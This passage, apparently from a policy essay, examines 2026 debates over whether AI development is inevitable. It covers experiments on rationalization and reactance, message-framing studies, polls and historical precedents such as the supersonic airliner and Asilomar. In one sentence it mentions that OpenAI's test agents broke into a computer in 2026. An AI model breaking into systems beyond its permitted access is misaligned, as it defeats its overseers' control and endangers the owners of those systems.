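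Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The Chinese phrase is a collective-choice framing because it treats control as something governments can secure. But it doesn't specify how fast AI should be developed or who would inspect the work, and a government could repeat it sincerely while racing to build superintelligence. Altman wrote nearly the same words on X that month.

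### After the companies asked for limits

Between June and September 2026, company leaders asked for binding rules and then for a slower pace, and the government became more active. At least one federal step came before the summer's proposals, so the order of events does not clearly show that politicians followed the companies. In his June essay, Amodei was already thanking the administration for an executive order that moved "incrementally towards a greater role for government in AI".

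Amodei credits events more than arguments. He writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI has strategic consequences for nations. Anthropic has an interest in describing its product as that powerful, but the government seems to have agreed with him, since the same fears led it to intervene over Anthropic's models. Officials acted on cybersecurity first, as we would expect if incidents and new capabilities drove policy.

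The midterm elections are a weaker explanation for what the government did, though they may help explain when it acted. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The accord's deadlines concern none of these issues. Signing it five weeks before the vote could still have helped an administration that wanted to look active. The elections could matter more in 2027, because Democrats won both houses of Congress.

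Merchant attributes the change to public alarm. By September, in his view, Trump's story of AI as an instrument of national power was "dying on the vine". It had been displaced by a more frightening story, that AI could exterminate humanity, which AI company leaders had helped spread. On this account, the leaders influenced policy through the public. Merchant also thinks the frightening story suits them, because it leaves Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to make enormous profits. His essay is commentary and doesn't measure whether the public's fears moved any official.

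If lobbying explains the accord, its terms should resemble what the companies wanted. They partly do, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all asked for outside scrutiny of frontier models. But Amodei had also asked for government power to block a dangerous model, which voluntary commitments don't provide. This result would have suited companies that privately preferred mild rules, but also an administration that opposed binding ones, whatever the companies had said.

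All the evidence about what moved lawmakers in 2026 is correlational. The incidents, the essays, the campaign and the accord came within about six months of one another, and each could have affected the others. Nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done if the company leaders had kept quiet. Witnesses and senators said similar things in the Senate hearings, but that doesn't show who convinced whom.

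### What companies say about rules and what they pay for

At the first hearing, Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Blumenthal thought their willingness was genuine, but he had heard similar offers from other industries. He said those industries tell senators "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then turn out to dislike every rule.

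The companies at that hearing already disagreed about which rules they favoured. Montgomery wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, and saw no need for a new agency. IBM mostly sells AI to other businesses, so rules about uses would have fallen partly on its customers. Altman wanted to license the most powerful models, and said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with lighter rules for start-ups and open-source developers. Licensing would have put some burden on OpenAI, but Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example because only large companies can afford to comply.

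Altman's support for licensing didn't last. In May 2025, when the Trump administration was hostile to regulation, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. In July 2026, after the mood in Washington had changed again, he proposed an international body to certify companies and countries. Both times his position moved in the same direction as Washington's, though he may have had good reasons for each change.

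Political spending also indicates what companies want. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its two proposals in June 2026, and had earlier given $20 million to a campaign group that favours AI safety rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used his own money to help fund Leading the Future, a rival group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Brockman also signed OpenAI's November statement calling for people to remain in control. The industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

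A company can support federal or international rules and oppose state ones without contradicting itself, because complying with fifty different laws is expensive and a state can't negotiate with China. This could explain why OpenAI proposed an international forum while, as Bores complained, trying to weaken or defeat audit requirements in Massachusetts and other states. But Congress has not yet passed a law requiring such audits, so when a company defeats a state's audit bill, only voluntary audits are left.

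## Experiments and surveys on public belief and trust

People who keep hearing that nobody can stop AI might come to accept it, or they might resent it more. Discourse studies can't show which happens, because they examine texts, not readers. Psychologists have found both reactions in experiments, but most of those experiments were about topics such as elections, tuition fees and traffic laws.

### Liking what seems likely

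Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people like an outcome more when they think it is more likely. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and Stanford University. It began with a prediction from experts who had supposedly come within 1 per cent of the result in the last four elections. The prediction had five versions, from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable it would be for them if each man became president.

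Republicans liked the idea of a Bush or Gore presidency more if they had read that that candidate would probably win. Democrats showed the same tendency for Gore and a weaker one for Bush that fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no clear pattern. Kay and colleagues call the partisans' response rationalization, in which people find good in what they expect to get and fault with what they expect to miss.

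The paper gives no standard measure of how large the effect was, but readers can calculate one from its F tests, which compare the differences between groups with the differences within them. For a test with *a* and *b* degrees of freedom, the share of variation that a factor explains, leaving aside what the other factors explain, is:

*aF* ÷ (*aF* + *b*)

The experts' prediction affected ratings of Bush, but only about a tenth as much as party did. The prediction explained about 4 per cent of the variance (partial η²; *F*(4, 271) = 2.96), and party explained about 42 per cent (*F*(2, 271) = 97.18).

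In their other study, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either an increase or a cut, and either very large or small. Students found large increases and large cuts more desirable when they were more likely, but likelihood made no difference for small changes. They still much preferred cuts to increases, so a large increase merely looked less bad when it was likely.

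The students didn't fully believe the trustees' numbers. Kay and colleagues asked a separate group of 183 students to rate how likely the change was, from 1 to 9. Those who read "20 per cent" averaged 4.3, and those who read "80 per cent" averaged 6.0. If students discount their own trustees' predictions about fees, the public will probably discount a chief executive's predictions about superintelligence.

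### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Reactance is the opposite tendency, in which people who are about to lose a freedom value it more and resent the restriction. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalize a restriction if it is certain to take effect and react against it if it might not.

In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. Another read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, as they probably would. The control group read nothing more. Compared with the control group, students told the law was certain liked it more (a standardized effect of 0.26), and students told it was only likely liked it less (−0.18, just short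 of significance). Among frequent drivers the effects were 0.41 and −0.40, while students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

In the second study, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. They said that phoning while driving mattered less to them when an American ban was certain, and more when the ban had even a small chance of failing. A ban in India had no such effect. This comparison answers the objection that people just assume an unopposed law must be good, since they could have assumed the same about an Indian law.

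Both studies were small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about this many people in each group:

*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The speed-limit study had about 25 people per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for a paragraph about speed limits. Statistically significant results from small studies also tend to overestimate the true effect, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance.

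Neither the 2002 paper nor the 2012 paper seems to have had a direct replication, and related research gives mixed results. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictions when nobody drew their attention to the restrictive part, or when they were too mentally busy to think about it. *Reactance revisited*, a study of vaccine mandates with 973 German and 1,394 American participants, reports that mandates provoked reactance among people who hadn't wanted the vaccine. But in *Turning Restriction Into Change*, a study of an environmental scheme with about 110 participants, neither of two mandatory versions produced significantly more reactance than a voluntary one.

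Rationalization research also draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. In a classic experiment, students write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that those who chose to write it will change their minds more than those who had no choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* repeated this experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant effect of choice. This weakens one of the theories that made the 2002 result seem plausible, but it isn't a failed replication of that result, since nobody in the 2002 studies had chosen the election forecast or the tuition fees.

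The 2002 and 2012 findings are also hard to reconcile. Students minded a large tuition increase less when it was 80 per cent likely than when it was 20 per cent likely, but drivers minded a very likely phone ban more than no ban at all. One possible explanation is that a ban takes away a freedom, while an election or a fee changes a person's circumstances. Another is that the studies made different comparisons. The tuition study had no group that read no forecast, so the threat of an increase may have annoyed everyone, and annoyed them less as it became more likely. But drivers resisted a very likely ban about as much as a somewhat likely one, which counts against the second explanation.

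### When a policy takes effect

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested the idea on real events by surveying people just before and just after a change took effect. When San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles, 29 residents answered before the ban and 50 in the week after it, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later group viewed the ban more favourably.

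Before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, Laurin asked smokers how much of their smoking they had done in those places. The 121 who answered a follow-up survey after the ban gave lower figures than they had at first, while the 127 who answered it just before the ban did not. It seems the smokers surveyed after the ban remembered their past in a way that made the ban less of a loss.

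The largest study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration. Afterwards, nearly twice as many had become more positive about him as had become more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought he performed badly at the ceremony. Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate how much opposition remains once it starts.

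The size of the change depends on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but that attitudes shifted less after the court legalized same-sex marriage.

### Predictions for AI

These findings lead to opposite predictions about how talk of inevitability affects people with a lot at stake in AI, such as workers who think it could take their jobs.

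| What people believe about a change AI will bring | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It is certain | Acceptance: they play down what they will lose | Phone ban and speed limits, 2012 |
| It is more likely than they thought | Acceptance: it looks less bad than before | Election and tuition, 2002 |
| It is very likely, but a vote could still stop it | Backlash: they value what they might lose more | Phone ban and speed limits, 2012 |
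| It has just taken effect | More acceptance than the week before | Three field studies, 2018 |

People with little at stake shouldn't change their minds much in any of these cases.

AI company leaders rarely present anything as completely certain, and by late 2026 Altman and Amodei were both saying that people could limit or slow AI. In the terms of the 2012 study, they had described AI as very likely but not quite settled, the message that provoked the most resistance. Laurin and colleagues suggested that citizens rationalize a regime while it seems permanent, then turn against it once they see similar regimes fall. By the same reasoning, a call to slow AI could increase opposition to AI just by making opposition seem useful.

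An audience can also disbelieve a claim of certainty. In these experiments, the claim that a law would take effect described the decision of a government with the power to carry it out. A chief executive who says that AI is inevitable has something to sell and can't pass a law. Listeners who suspect a sales pitch may hear "this will happen" as "we want this to happen", and the 2012 study suggests that they may then resist.

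AI also has no single start date, as an inauguration does, because people encounter it gradually in their phones, offices and schools. The 2018 finding applies better to changes that happen on a set date, such as an employer's switch to AI customer service. If it holds there, staff would complain less in the week after the switch than in the week before, and the employer could mistake their adjustment for approval.

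### What FrameWorks measured

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, has tested messages about human control of AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) combines three kinds of evidence.

| Method | Participants | Fieldwork | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | 7,867 US adults, in waves of 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 | July 2022 to March 2023 | People who read a message against people who read none |
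| Focus groups | 36 people in six sessions | August 2023 | None; researchers observed the discussion |
| Interviews | Two rounds of 50 people | December 2022 and August 2024 | The same person before and after a message |

In the last survey experiment, two messages explained that people choose an AI system's data, design and check the system, and interpret its results. One message added that people's biases affect those results. Participants then rated statements such as "AI does not need human input" and "Humans aren't necessary to develop AI."

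Agreement that AI doesn't need humans was 4.4 and 6.2 per cent lower among readers of the two messages than in the control group, which read nothing. Only one of these differences was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The experiment split 3,379 people among 14 messages and the control group, with about 225 in each, so by the formula above it could reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The institute also tested every message on several outcomes. With five outcomes, there would be 70 comparisons, and three or four would look significant by chance even if no message had any effect.

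The result also shows little more than that participants understood the messages, which state that AI can't work without people. After reading them, participants agreed slightly more with that claim. This doesn't show that they thought AI could be stopped, because people can take part in something that none of them can stop alone. The race argument itself relies on human involvement, since people run the rival companies and governments.

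The evidence about fatalism comes from the interviews and focus groups. Some participants had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. When they read that AI isn't conscious, they seemed reassured and began to talk about it as something humans can control. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, turns this into general advice and says that separating AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear". But the interviews had no control group, and participants may have agreed with the reassuring message out of politeness.

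The reassurance is also partly mistaken. The institute treats the fear that AI could take over as a misconception, but an AI system doesn't need to be conscious to break into a computer, as OpenAI's test agents did in 2026. People who feel more in control because they have come to think AI is harmless may see less need to control it. Researchers would learn more from a message that described a serious danger and a way to prevent it.

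The second wave came closer to comparing the framings that company leaders use. One message said that "we" as a society have a responsibility to make sure AI benefits the public, and another said almost the same about the government. The FrameWorks Institute also asked whether people felt confident that government, corporations or society could reduce bias in AI, but its methods supplement gives only the wording of these questions, not the results. None of the messages said that AI was inevitable or had a company accept responsibility.

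The institute is open about its aims. In its guide, it describes helping "progressive movements" win support for stronger governance of AI, and advises campaigners not to lead with stories of an unstoppable force. It also says that describing AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation, though the main report's only evidence for that framing comes from interviews. An organisation with a cause can do careful research, and others can repeat this work because the institute published the full text of its messages. But it has a reason to highlight the messages that worked. The fieldwork is also old. The first experiment began four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the latest interviews took place more than two years ago.

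### How far short messages move opinion

In a March 2024 experiment, the researchers Menon and Zhang gave three groups of Americans a short text in which experts predicted that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read the nearest date weren't significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant one. Menon described Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation as "stubborn". All three texts presented the arrival of AI as a given and differed only in the date, so the experiment can't show how people would react if they thought somebody could prevent it.

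*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022), an earlier survey experiment, found that a story about automation didn't increase Americans' support for government intervention. One reason was that they didn't think automation was especially unfair to workers and thought firms were justified in using it. If that is still true, making job losses more vivid won't do much for a campaign to regulate AI unless people also think someone has behaved badly. Describing AI's effects as inevitable could then weaken support for regulation without changing what people expect to happen, because it suggests that nobody is to blame.

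People's views of AI's environmental effects seem easier to change. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave positive or negative messages to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive messages made people more optimistic, reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for subsidies. Perhaps most people have thought less about AI's electricity use than about their own jobs, so their opinions about it are less settled.

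These experiments measure how people respond to one message, usually within minutes. By 2026, most people have already heard many confident predictions about AI. If one more prediction makes no difference, the earlier ones may have had no effect either, or they may already have had their full effect.

### An experiment on the three framings

No published experiment seems to have directly compared the inevitability, collective-choice and own-responsibility framings of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a useful design for part of the question. Participants compare two proposed regulations that differ in their purpose, in whether they are national or international, and in whether government authorities or technology firms would write them. These features vary independently, so a researcher can separate the effect of each. But participants don't read a company's account of whether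 AI is inevitable or who is responsible for it.

The same approach could work for framings. Every participant would read a short news item about a company that is building AI to do most office work, followed by any combination of these three sentences:

- "This technology is coming, whatever anyone does."
- "Congress can decide how quickly companies introduce it."
- "If our system causes harm, our company will pay for it."

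There are eight combinations, counting the one with none of the sentences. Testing combinations matters because leaders often use several framings in one speech, and "whatever anyone does" may have a different effect when the next sentence says that Congress can act. With 3,200 participants, 400 would read each version. Each sentence would be shown to 1,600 people and not the other 1,600, so the experiment could detect an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. It could detect one sentence changing the effect of another only if the change were about twice that size.

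Half of those who read the inevitability sentence could instead read that the technology is "almost certainly" coming. If the 2012 findings apply to AI, people who fear for their jobs should respond to this version with backlash rather than acceptance. Comparing two groups of 800 would be enough to detect an overall difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, but among the smaller number of worried workers, only a larger difference would be detectable.

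The researchers should measure several responses separately:

- Belief: "If the US government tried to slow AI, how likely is it that it would succeed?", from 0 to 100.
- Liking: how good or bad it would be for them if AI could do most office work.
- Policy: whether they support a law that lets government block the release of an unsafe model.
- Action: how much of their payment for taking part they give to a group that campaigns for such a law.
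- Trust and blame: whether they trust the company, and who they think should pay after reading that its AI has caused harm.

Acceptance would mean liking for AI rises and donations fall, and backlash would mean the reverse. A message could also make people think a slowdown is less likely without making them want it any less. The last item would test whether calling the technology inevitable works as an excuse. If people who read that it was coming anyway blame the company less for the harm, a company would benefit from saying so, even if nobody liked AI any better.

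Asking the questions again two weeks later would show whether the effects last. The experiment would still measure only the effect of one more message on people who have heard similar ones for years, because it would be hard to find a control group that had never heard the claim that AI is inevitable.

### What surveys ask and what they miss

Americans have favoured regulating AI for several years. In polls about a pause on AI research, support has ranged from 51 to 61 per cent and opposition from 19 to 25 per cent. Support was lowest when the question was worded most neutrally, but even then there were twice as many supporters as opponents.

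The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 poll in which 58 per cent of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, with little difference between the two parties. Sixty per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said they believed AI will threaten the future of humanity. Agree-or-disagree questions can exaggerate support for a statement, because some respondents agree with almost anything. But only 29 per cent in each party agreed that AI would make them more productive, so these respondents weren't agreeing with everything.

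The parties differ more about what the government has done so far. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said it had done too little. Some of that 24-point gap may have little to do with AI, because people judge the government's record partly by who is in power. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, began from the observation that AI hadn't become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies.

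These questions don't cover whether anybody can stop or slow AI. The evidence about people's sense of control comes mostly from small interview studies. Meier et al. (2026) interviewed 13 people, who often felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable and beyond individual control. They were right that no individual controls it, so the interviews would be more informative about inevitability if they also covered what people thought a government could do.

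Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, use the term "AI resignation" for young people's experience of AI as an overpowering force that leaves them little say over the future. They connect this to the technology industry's claims of inevitability. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* similarly argues that such narratives reduce people's sense of agency. Both could be right, but finding resignation among people who have heard these claims doesn't show that the claims caused it. Young people might also feel powerless because their school bought an AI system without asking them, or because they are looking for work while employers cut entry-level jobs.

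Trust is difficult to measure with questions about regulation. A person may want strict rules because she trusts the government, or because she distrusts the companies even more than she distrusts the government. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats trust and perceived risk as separate influences on support for regulation, using a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. The survey's terms ranged from "robots/AIs" to "chatbots", and people may well trust a chatbot that helps with homework more than the company that makes it.

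Pollsters who want to know whether companies gain trust by describing AI's effects as their own responsibility should also ask what people trust a company to do. Someone could trust Anthropic to test its models competently but not to delay a profitable release. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its pledge to stop training, which might have lowered trust in its promises without changing trust in its competence. A single question about "trust in AI companies" would not distinguish between these two kinds of trust.

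It is just as hard to say whether the September 2026 calls to slow down changed public opinion. Polls that asked the same question of comparable samples in August and October are hard to find, and ordinary polls would miss a modest shift. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people each has a sampling error of about 4 points, so a change in support from 58 to 61 per cent would fall within it. Even a large shift would have several possible causes. In September alone, Amodei published his essay, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the White House signed its accord with the companies, all during an election campaign in which AI was an issue.

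A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could test this better by comparing people who had heard about Amodei's essay with people who hadn't, and checking whether the two groups already differed in August. If hearing the head of an AI company say that developers must slow down made a slowdown seem possible, the belief that nobody can slow AI should have weakened most among people who had heard about the essay.

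### Wanting a slowdown but expecting none

A person can want AI to slow down and still be sure that it won't, because her expectation depends on what she thinks other people will do, not on whether she prefers a slower future to a faster one. In the second of the two games used earlier to describe the AI race, a country that wants a joint pause still races if it doubts that the other country will pause. A voter can reason the same way about China, Congress or other voters.

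If people rationalize what they expect by coming to like it, those who think an AI slowdown is impossible should want one somewhat less. But the effect in the 2002 election study was small compared with that of party loyalty, and the Stanford students never came to prefer higher fees to lower ones. A person with strong reasons to fear AI could therefore still want it stopped after years of hearing that it is unstoppable.

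To find out how many people think this way, pollsters have to ask the same respondents both questions.

| | Thinks a slowdown is possible | Thinks it is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a slowdown | Has a reason to campaign for one | Resigned |
| Doesn't want one | Has a reason to campaign against it | Has no reason to do anything |

Separate polls can't fill in this table. Suppose one finds that 60 per cent of people want a slowdown, and another finds that 60 per cent think it is impossible. The resigned group, who hold both views, could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent of the public. If it is 20 per cent, two-thirds of those who want a slowdown think it could happen, and a politician who proposed one would already have a base of support. If it is 60 per cent, everyone who wants a slowdown thinks it is impossible, and the politician would first have to persuade them otherwise.

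## Past technologies that were said to be unstoppable

A politician trying to convince resigned voters that AI development can be slowed could cite technologies that people called unstoppable and then stopped. An opponent could cite others that spread despite riots and treaties.

### The American supersonic airliner

In the early 1960s, the American aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force saw a supersonic airliner as "the next inevitable advance in commercial aviation", according to *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974). Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and the Soviet Union had a rival project. Some American officials seemed to realize that the technology was premature, but felt there was "no way to escape the logic of international competition".

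President John F. Kennedy committed the government to an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, a day after Pan American World Airways announced options on six Concordes. "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle," he said in private, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. Supporters later warned that without one, the balance of trade would worsen by about $16 billion (American Heritage, *Here Comes Superplane*).

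Kennedy told Congress that three things could justify ending the supersonic transport project: technical failure, poor economics and sonic booms that the public would not accept. By 1969 the project had all three problems. Boeing's design had grown from a planned 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and a heavier plane makes a louder boom. In 1964, the government subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, each weaker than those the new design would produce at cruising speed. More than 15,000 people complained, and about a quarter of the residents polled did not think they could learn to live with the noise.

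President Richard Nixon commissioned two reviews of the supersonic transport (SST), and both were unfavourable. He still announced in September 1969, "The SST is going to be built." But opposition had been growing since 1967, when William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard–MIT physics laboratory, co-founded a citizens' league against the sonic boom, which he ran in his spare time. The Senate voted against funding the plane in December 1970, Congress ended the project the following spring, and in May the Senate voted 58 to 37 against reviving it.

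The plane would probably have lost money. Najeeb Halaby, who had promoted it as head of the aviation agency, later said it would have been "a financial disaster for all concerned". Congress therefore gave up much less by stopping it than it would have by stopping a profitable technology. But the government had known since 1963 that the commercial case was weak, and it carried on until public opposition made the plane an election issue.

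The race argument also turned out badly, because American manufacturers lost very little by dropping out. Their rivals carried on, but they built just 20 Concordes, including six that never served an airline, and only the British and French state airlines bought any.

In June 2026, the US government proposed a noise standard that would let it repeal its 1970s ban on civil supersonic flight over land, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's press release *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight* (2026). If quieter supersonic airliners succeed, someone could say that the technology was inevitable and that Congress only delayed it, though the delay would have lasted more than half a century.

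### A pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. Some of them worried that this recombinant DNA could create new diseases. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* urging scientists not to start two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into them.

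The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists everywhere complied, and calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. In the DNA Learning Center's interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg says the word "moratorium" is misleading because the letter singled out certain experiments and did not ask the whole field to stop.

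The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the danger. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. In 1976, the US government issued binding rules for the research it funded. European scientists took part too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped produce guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

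Opponents of precautions complained more that they would hinder research than that they would be futile. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, the Yale researcher Francis Black warned that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him as saying, "It behooves us to accept some risk." The episode therefore tests the general belief that competing researchers can't hold back, rather than a famous prediction, and these researchers did hold back for seven months.

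It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, that their leaders mostly knew one another, and that nobody had a product to sell. Genentech was founded only in 1976, and engineered insulin reached patients in 1982. A seven-month pause on two kinds of experiment is also closer to the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants than to a halt to AI development.

### Cloning and gene-edited babies

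Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. That year the Princeton biologist Lee Silver argued in *Remaking Eden* that people would inevitably use cloning and genetic engineering to have children, and that markets would determine how, whatever governments wanted. In 2002 the company Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby but never produced any evidence, and nobody has shown that a human clone exists.

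Many countries prohibited reproductive cloning, but the United States never passed a federal ban, so laws can't fully explain why human cloning hasn't taken hold. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and cloned animals often die young or have serious defects. A doctor who tried to clone a person would risk many miscarriages and a child with serious health problems, all for the few customers who couldn't have children another way.

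Editing an embryo's genes is easy enough that one scientist broke the norm against it. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Although he had already made the choice himself, he presented it as a collective one, telling the Associated Press, "Society will decide what to do next."

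Other scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui after he announced in 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies, a pair of twins. A third edited child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. No other scientist reported such a birth in the seven years after his announcement, so his breach of the norm did not start a race.

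However, the system failed to catch him. Several foreign scientists knew about his plans but did not warn the public, and most people learned of the experiment only when he and journalists revealed it. The norm may also be weakening. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Silver could still be right about editing, although he has been wrong about cloning for almost thirty years.

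### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, predicted in 1962 that the country would have about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. Utilities then began ordering reactors so quickly that by 1967 the commission had raised its forecast to about 150 gigawatts. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 gigawatts, a little more than the first forecast and just over a third of the second.

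Longer-range forecasts of nuclear power were less accurate. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have roughly 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency thought the world might have as much as 4,450 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. It had about 350, or 8 per cent of that.

People still disagree about why nuclear power stalled. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* emphasizes public opposition and safety rules, which it says made American plants ten times as expensive to build. But after the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity also grew more slowly and interest rates rose. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and they cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Politics clearly explains some of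 the differences between countries. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, whereas Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum.

AI Impacts also describes how a shortfall can perpetuate itself. The cost of a technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time its total production doubles. Suppose that fraction is 20 per cent for reactors. Going from 100 reactors to 1,000 takes about 3.3 doublings, so the cost of the thousandth would be:

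0.8^3.3 ≈ 0.48 of the cost of the hundredth

A country that stops at 100 reactors therefore pays about twice as much for each one as it would have at 1,000, and the high price discourages it from building more. This is the reverse of what Thomas Hughes called technological momentum, in which a system becomes harder to stop as it grows.

Nuclear weapons spread less than governments feared, though further than opponents hoped. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. Kennedy had added "unless we are successful", so he was giving a warning, which may have helped to prevent what it described. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. International inspectors discouraged new programmes, as did American promises to defend allies and threats to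 abandon them.

Most governments that considered building nuclear weapons never built them. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten countries have built weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. On these figures, about 70 per cent of the programmes never produced a bomb, though the figure is less impressive because some of them were little more than discussions.

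This restraint came only after the United States had destroyed two cities, and it never stopped the most determined governments, such as North Korea's. It limited how many states got the bomb but did not prevent the bomb from being built. This precedent is reassuring if the danger of AI grows with the number of developers, but not if the danger comes from the first superintelligence.

### Textile machines

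In 1779, after crowds in Lancashire had destroyed spinning and carding machines, magistrates at Preston made an early version of the race argument. They resolved that if Parliament banned the machines, people would only set them up abroad, which would hurt British trade. Later events supported this argument. Britain banned the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843, but Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, memorized the designs, sailed to America in 1789 and helped start a textile industry there.

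Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their wages and trades, broke machines across the Midlands and the north, but mill owners kept buying more. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later. The machines were profitable within a few years, many people could afford a small mill, and workers could not stop all the owners at once.

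But mill owners had the government's help as well as an economic advantage. Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. Parliament had also made choices about the machines' effects. In 1808 it rejected a minimum wage for weavers, many of whom later became destitute. The magistrates were probably right that nobody could keep the machines out of the world, but that does not show that the weavers' poverty was also inevitable.

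The date of mechanisation was not fixed either. Maas points out that people had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733. English investors also neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

### Where AI fits

The table compares these technologies at the time people were arguing about them. The entries are rough judgements.

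| Technology | Cost of entry | Gain to whoever builds it | Number of actors | Ease of detecting violations | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
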